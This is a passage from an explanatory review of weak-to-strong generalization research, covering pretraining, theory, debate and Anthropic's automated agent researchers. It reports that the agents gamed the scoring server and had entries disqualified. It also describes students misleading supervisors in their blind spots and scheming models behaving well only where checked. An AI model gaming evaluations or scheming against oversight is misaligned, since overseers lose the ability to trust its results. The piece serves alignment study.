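The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The strong models' pretraining data included human text about many of the tested subjects, and may have included some of the questions in another form. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models performed about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Pretraining data would contain no human examples of a superhuman skill, so such a skill might be harder to elicit.

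To test whether the effect requires such examples, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The better student reached 64.2%, compared with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. So elicitation can work for knowledge that a model has never seen expressed as labels, though recognizing objects is not a superhuman skill.

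Weak-to-strong generalization does seem to depend on some kind of pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of versions of models from two language model families, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. That fits the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, so the method can't be expected to supply knowledge that pretraining left out.

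### Students that mislead their supervisors

Average accuracy doesn't show whether the supervisor could catch a student's remaining errors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model labeled which of two responses was less harmful, while a second training signal, such as examples of helpful responses, pushed the student toward a different goal and made it lose some of its accuracy on harmlessness.

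The researchers then counted how many of the answers that had become wrong were ones where a strong model trained on ground truth was confident of the right answer and the weak model was not. In their reward-model tests, the share was around 20% or higher, and sometimes over 50%. The share grew as the gap between the models widened.

Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception and suggest that the student can detect gaps in its supervisor's knowledge. However, their measure only records where the errors occur, and a simpler explanation is that the supervisor's low-confidence labels push the student only weakly toward the right answer, or even away from it, so a competing goal overrides them first. Keeping only the supervisor's correct, high-confidence labels did not help, which fits this explanation because it removes the training examples where the supervisor's confidence is low.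 Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the problem somewhat.

Whatever the cause, a supervisor who reviewed the student's work would tend to miss these errors. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which the student becomes confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. The confidence loss could make this worse.

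Deliberate deception would be harder to deal with. A model with goals of its own might behave well where people can check its work and pursue those goals where they can't. Alignment researchers call this scheming. The plan Burns and colleagues outline assumes that pretrained models don't scheme. Jan Leike, one of those colleagues, acknowledges in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that using the method on work nobody can check requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, which Leike calls "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

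Ansh, in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, also doubts that anyone could become confident that the method works on scheming models. Ansh considers a test in which one team trains models to sabotage a technique and another has to show that it still works. A commenter expects every weak-to-strong technique to fail such a test but expects some ways of strengthening human oversight to pass. Ansh thinks the test may be too harsh because some techniques examine a model's internal workings, which the sabotaging team could alter in ways that a scheming model probably couldn't by itself.

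### Strengthening the supervisor as well

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, people might ask a model to criticize a response, split a task into parts they can check, or listen to two models argue opposite sides. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong methods try to train a better model from the labels available, so the two can be used together.

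Leike lists eight ways to combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization. In one, people judge debates between models, and the strongest available model learns to extend their judgments to new debates. Another trains the main model through scalable oversight and uses a weak-to-strong reward model only to check it, which avoids most of the need to trust generalization that people can't verify. But Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models without using them to train an assistant. An assistant trained to maximize a reward model's score may find responses that exploit its remaining errors, and Leike notes that they had not yet studied how well a weak-to-strong reward model would withstand this.

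There is some evidence that debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained weak models with arguments from strong debaters as extra context. They also combined several weak models into one supervisor, which is slightly closer to Snorkel's use of multiple sources. This improved results on OpenAI's language tasks.

For debate to help, the supervisor apparently has to be able to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat simpler methods when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that additional turns of debate helped a weakened judge but not a standard one. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Both findings would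 make sense if debate mainly helps judges that can follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem alone.

Ansh also suggests relying less on weak labels. Some subjects, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, may be as difficult as alignment research but easier for people to evaluate. Developers could train a model on those subjects with reliable labels and hope its good behavior carries over to alignment research. But a scheming model could tell the subjects apart and behave well only where people can check its work.

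## Two later tests: a two-word rule and an automated search for methods

Burns and colleagues could not fully explain why strong students gained a lot on some tasks and almost nothing on others. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) looked for an explanation that would also cover hand-written rules. They treat both a rule and a small language model as a labeler that labels some examples, sometimes wrongly, and may abstain on the rest.

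A student can improve on such a supervisor in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the pseudolabels on the examples that have them. In coverage expansion, it also does well on examples that were left out of training because the supervisor abstained on them. Snorkel's end model did this when it recognized a side effect of magnesium in a sentence on which all 33 labeling functions had abstained.

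### What the older theory left out

Ratner and colleagues' 2016 proof assumes that the text carries no information about the true label beyond the rules' votes. Lang and colleagues object that an end model would then have nothing to gain from the text. Two reviews with the same votes would be equally likely to be positive, so even a perfect classifier would have to give them the same label, and it could only guess when every rule abstained.

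The error bound that Fu and colleagues proved for their 2020 label model has a similar problem. In a simple case with two equally common classes, where the labels have the same coverage and error rate in both, it reduces to

error ≤ P(covered) × 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered)

where α is the error rate of the labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the bound on the covered examples is 64%, so it can't show that a student corrects anything. It also counts every uncovered example as an error, although guessing would get half of them right. Theories of noisy labels fit no better, because most of them treat errors as random, and a rule gives the same review the same wrong label every time.

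The older bounds also do not account for what kind of model the student is. Suppose a rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words. It would repeat all the rule's errors and have to guess on reviews where the rule abstains. The rule is harder to copy for a student that uses a pretrained model's representation of the whole text. In OpenAI's earlier tests, too, students gained almost nothing once they could easily reproduce their supervisor's errors.

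### Expansion

The new theory relies on neighbors, which are similar examples, such as a review and its paraphrase. The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive and correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" negative. A robust student gives neighbors like these the same answer, so if it is right about the second phrase, it can't copy the rule's mistake on the first.

Expansion measures how well neighbors connect the reviews the rule labels correctly to those it labels wrongly. Among the negative reviews that the rule covers, a student might get some group of the correctly labeled ones right. The expansion is c if, for every such group that is large enough, the share of wrongly labeled reviews with a neighbor in the group is at least c times the share of correctly labeled reviews that are in the group. With c = 0.8, a robust student that is right on 90% of the correctly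 labeled reviews must be right on at least 72% of the wrongly labeled ones.

The paper's main theorem on pseudolabel correction turns this into a limit on the student's errors, provided that the student fits the labels fairly closely:

true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr / (1 − 2α)

Here r is the share of examples on which the student isn't robust. If c and r are both zero, the limit is the student's disagreement with the labels plus the labels' error rate. A larger c lowers the limit, and once the limit falls below α, the student must be more accurate than its labels. A second version of the theorem requires only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors.

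### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tried the two-word rule on film reviews from IMDb. Their student was a linear classifier that used text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. To find neighbors, they had a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 rewrite reviews that the rule had mislabeled until the rule labeled them correctly.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
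|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Bound from the theorem, without the robustness term | 9% | 37% |
| Tighter bound | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error rate | 4% | 35% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The tighter bound, which comes from the proof, is a matter of counting. Out of 1,000 covered negative reviews, the rule labels 890 correctly and 110 wrongly, and the student disagrees with it on 120. Suppose that in x of those disagreements the rule is right and the student wrong. In the other 120 − x, the student has corrected the rule. Expansion then requires

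(120 − x) / 110 ≥ 0.848 × (890 − x) / 890

so x is at most about 30. The student's errors are these x reviews plus the wrong labels it failed to correct, 110 − (120 − x), for a total of 2x − 10. That is at most about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

For positive reviews, the same calculation gives 37%, which is above the rule's own error rate of 33%. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee any correction, and the student did slightly worse than the rule.

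The theory distinguished the two cases correctly, but this is one small test, and the bounds are probably too favorable. Finding the group of reviews with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers retrained the student on different samples and took the lowest value they found, though the true value could be lower. The figures also assume a perfectly robust student.

The evidence for coverage expansion was clearer. Where the rule abstained, the student misclassified 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on these positive reviews than on positive reviews the rule covered, presumably because they didn't contain the misleading word "horrible". A 1998 theorem by Blum and Mitchell on co-training is a special case of the theorem behind this result. In co-training, two models with different views of the same examples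 label data for each other.

### Examples that teach more than the supervisor knows

*Theoretical Analysis* offers no new training method, but Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* to ask which examples a student should train on. They distinguish easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. For example, the supervisor can label the review "Horrible. I checked my watch every five minutes" from its first word. The student can learn from the same review that checking one's watch is a bad sign, and then recognize negative reviews that contain only that clue. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both kinds of pattern.

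These patterns aren't marked in real data, so Shin and colleagues estimate where they are. Examples on which the supervisor has low confidence probably contain only hard patterns. Among the rest, the method classifies as overlapping those whose representations align most closely with a low-confidence example. The researchers tested this on 19 datasets with a small language model supervising a larger one, and on nine with Snorkel's label model supervising a small neural network. In both settings, students generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose. On some datasets, the student did not beat its supervisor because there were too few overlapping examples or the method detected them too poorly.

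A supervisor also seems to help more when its errors differ from the student's. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 82% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

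If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. After the researchers controlled for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

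Goel and colleagues also looked at where the students' correct answers came from. When the supervisor was wrong and a strong model trained on ground truth was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, as expected if training elicits existing knowledge. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on ground truth was wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time. They conclude that the student had also learned something from the supervisor, though a second model trained on ground truth would probably get some of those questions right too. The accuracy of the model trained on ground truth, known as the strong ceiling, is therefore not a true upper limit. It averaged 86.3% in these tests, but a student that was right whenever either that model or the supervisor was right would have reached 89.2%.

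Training one model on another's labels will help less if models' errors become more alike. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. That is a problem for anyone who wants several AI judges to catch one another's errors. However, they compared models of similar accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether strong models' errors are becoming more like those of much weaker models or of people. The study also covers only models from early 2025 or before.

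### When weak labels fail

Several recent proofs describe conditions under which weak labels help or fail, though all of them simplify real training. Yao and colleagues' 2026 study of language models at different stages of pretraining includes a proof about a single hard concept. A student that starts from random values can't learn this concept from the available data, even if every label is correct. Pretraining, which the proof represents as finding the strongest pattern in unlabeled data, can bring the student close enough to the concept for training on weak labels to bring it closer. The student stops improving at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

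In real models, the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from a model's internal values. This accuracy predicted success with weak labels better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. The result supports the idea of elicitation, as does a proof for small neural networks in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026). In the proof, pretraining roughly narrows down where the student model can find a concept, and weak labels are then enough for it to find the concept without losing other knowledge. Awano and Suzuki tested this only on synthetic data.

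The number of labels also matters. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies linear models that fit every training label exactly. As the data grows, the student either approaches perfect accuracy or does no better than guessing, depending on how many weak labels it gets. The student can succeed even when those labels are barely better than coin flips and it has the capacity to copy the supervisor perfectly. Its features emphasize the true pattern more than the supervisor's do, so the weak signal in the labels accumulates over enough examples.

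Training can also go on too long. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the gap between the student's error and the supervisor's can't exceed a limit that shrinks as the two models' predictions converge. Training on weak labels makes the predictions converge, so it eventually prevents the student from outperforming the supervisor. A similar limit applies to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will also be overconfident.

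### Anthropic's automated search

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents, all copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6, to search for better training methods. Each agent could write code, train models and share findings with the others, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

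The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, much like the reward-modeling task on which OpenAI's students had gained least. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents were also free to invent new methods, so the comparison doesn't measure skill alone.

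One of the agents' methods, "EM posterior", reached 0.78 by estimating the supervisor's error rates without ground truth, as a label model does for its sources. It first prompts the untrained strong model in several ways to choose the better response, showing the responses in both orders, and averages the answers to get a starting probability. It then estimates how often the supervisor is right on different kinds of examples, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it.

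Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right on 60% of similar examples. A scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and B scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the new label gives A a probability of 61%. If the supervisor were right on 90% of similar examples, the label would give B a probability of 79%. The student trains on these labels, its predictions help produce better labels, and the cycle runs twice.

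Dawid and Skene's method runs a similar cycle with many observers, but EM posterior has only two sources, and one of them is the student. Agreement alone can't reveal the accuracies of two sources, because many pairs of accuracies fit the same rate of agreement. EM posterior therefore has to rely on the strong model's confidence. If that model is confidently wrong, EM posterior will attribute the disagreement to an error by the supervisor.

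Another method, "overlap density", reached 0.75 by training on only half of the examples. It favors examples whose weak label can be predicted from the strong model's internal representation and matches the labels of similar examples. It also favors examples that have many close neighbors and on which the supervisor is moderately confident.

Wen and colleagues describe this idea as "alien", but in 2024 Shin and colleagues had already given its name to a method that also uses the supervisor's confidence to help select examples. The earlier method selects examples that resemble those the supervisor finds hard, whereas the agents' version mostly selects examples whose labels match those of similar examples. That would filter out isolated mistakes, but similar reviews that all had the same wrong label could pass.

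### How far the results carry over

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their test-set results. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from luck or from fitting those particular examples. The agents also gamed the scoring in several ways, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned method's result. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for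 the new tasks but not the method itself.

They also tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they asked for only a one-letter answer and didn't let the model reason first.
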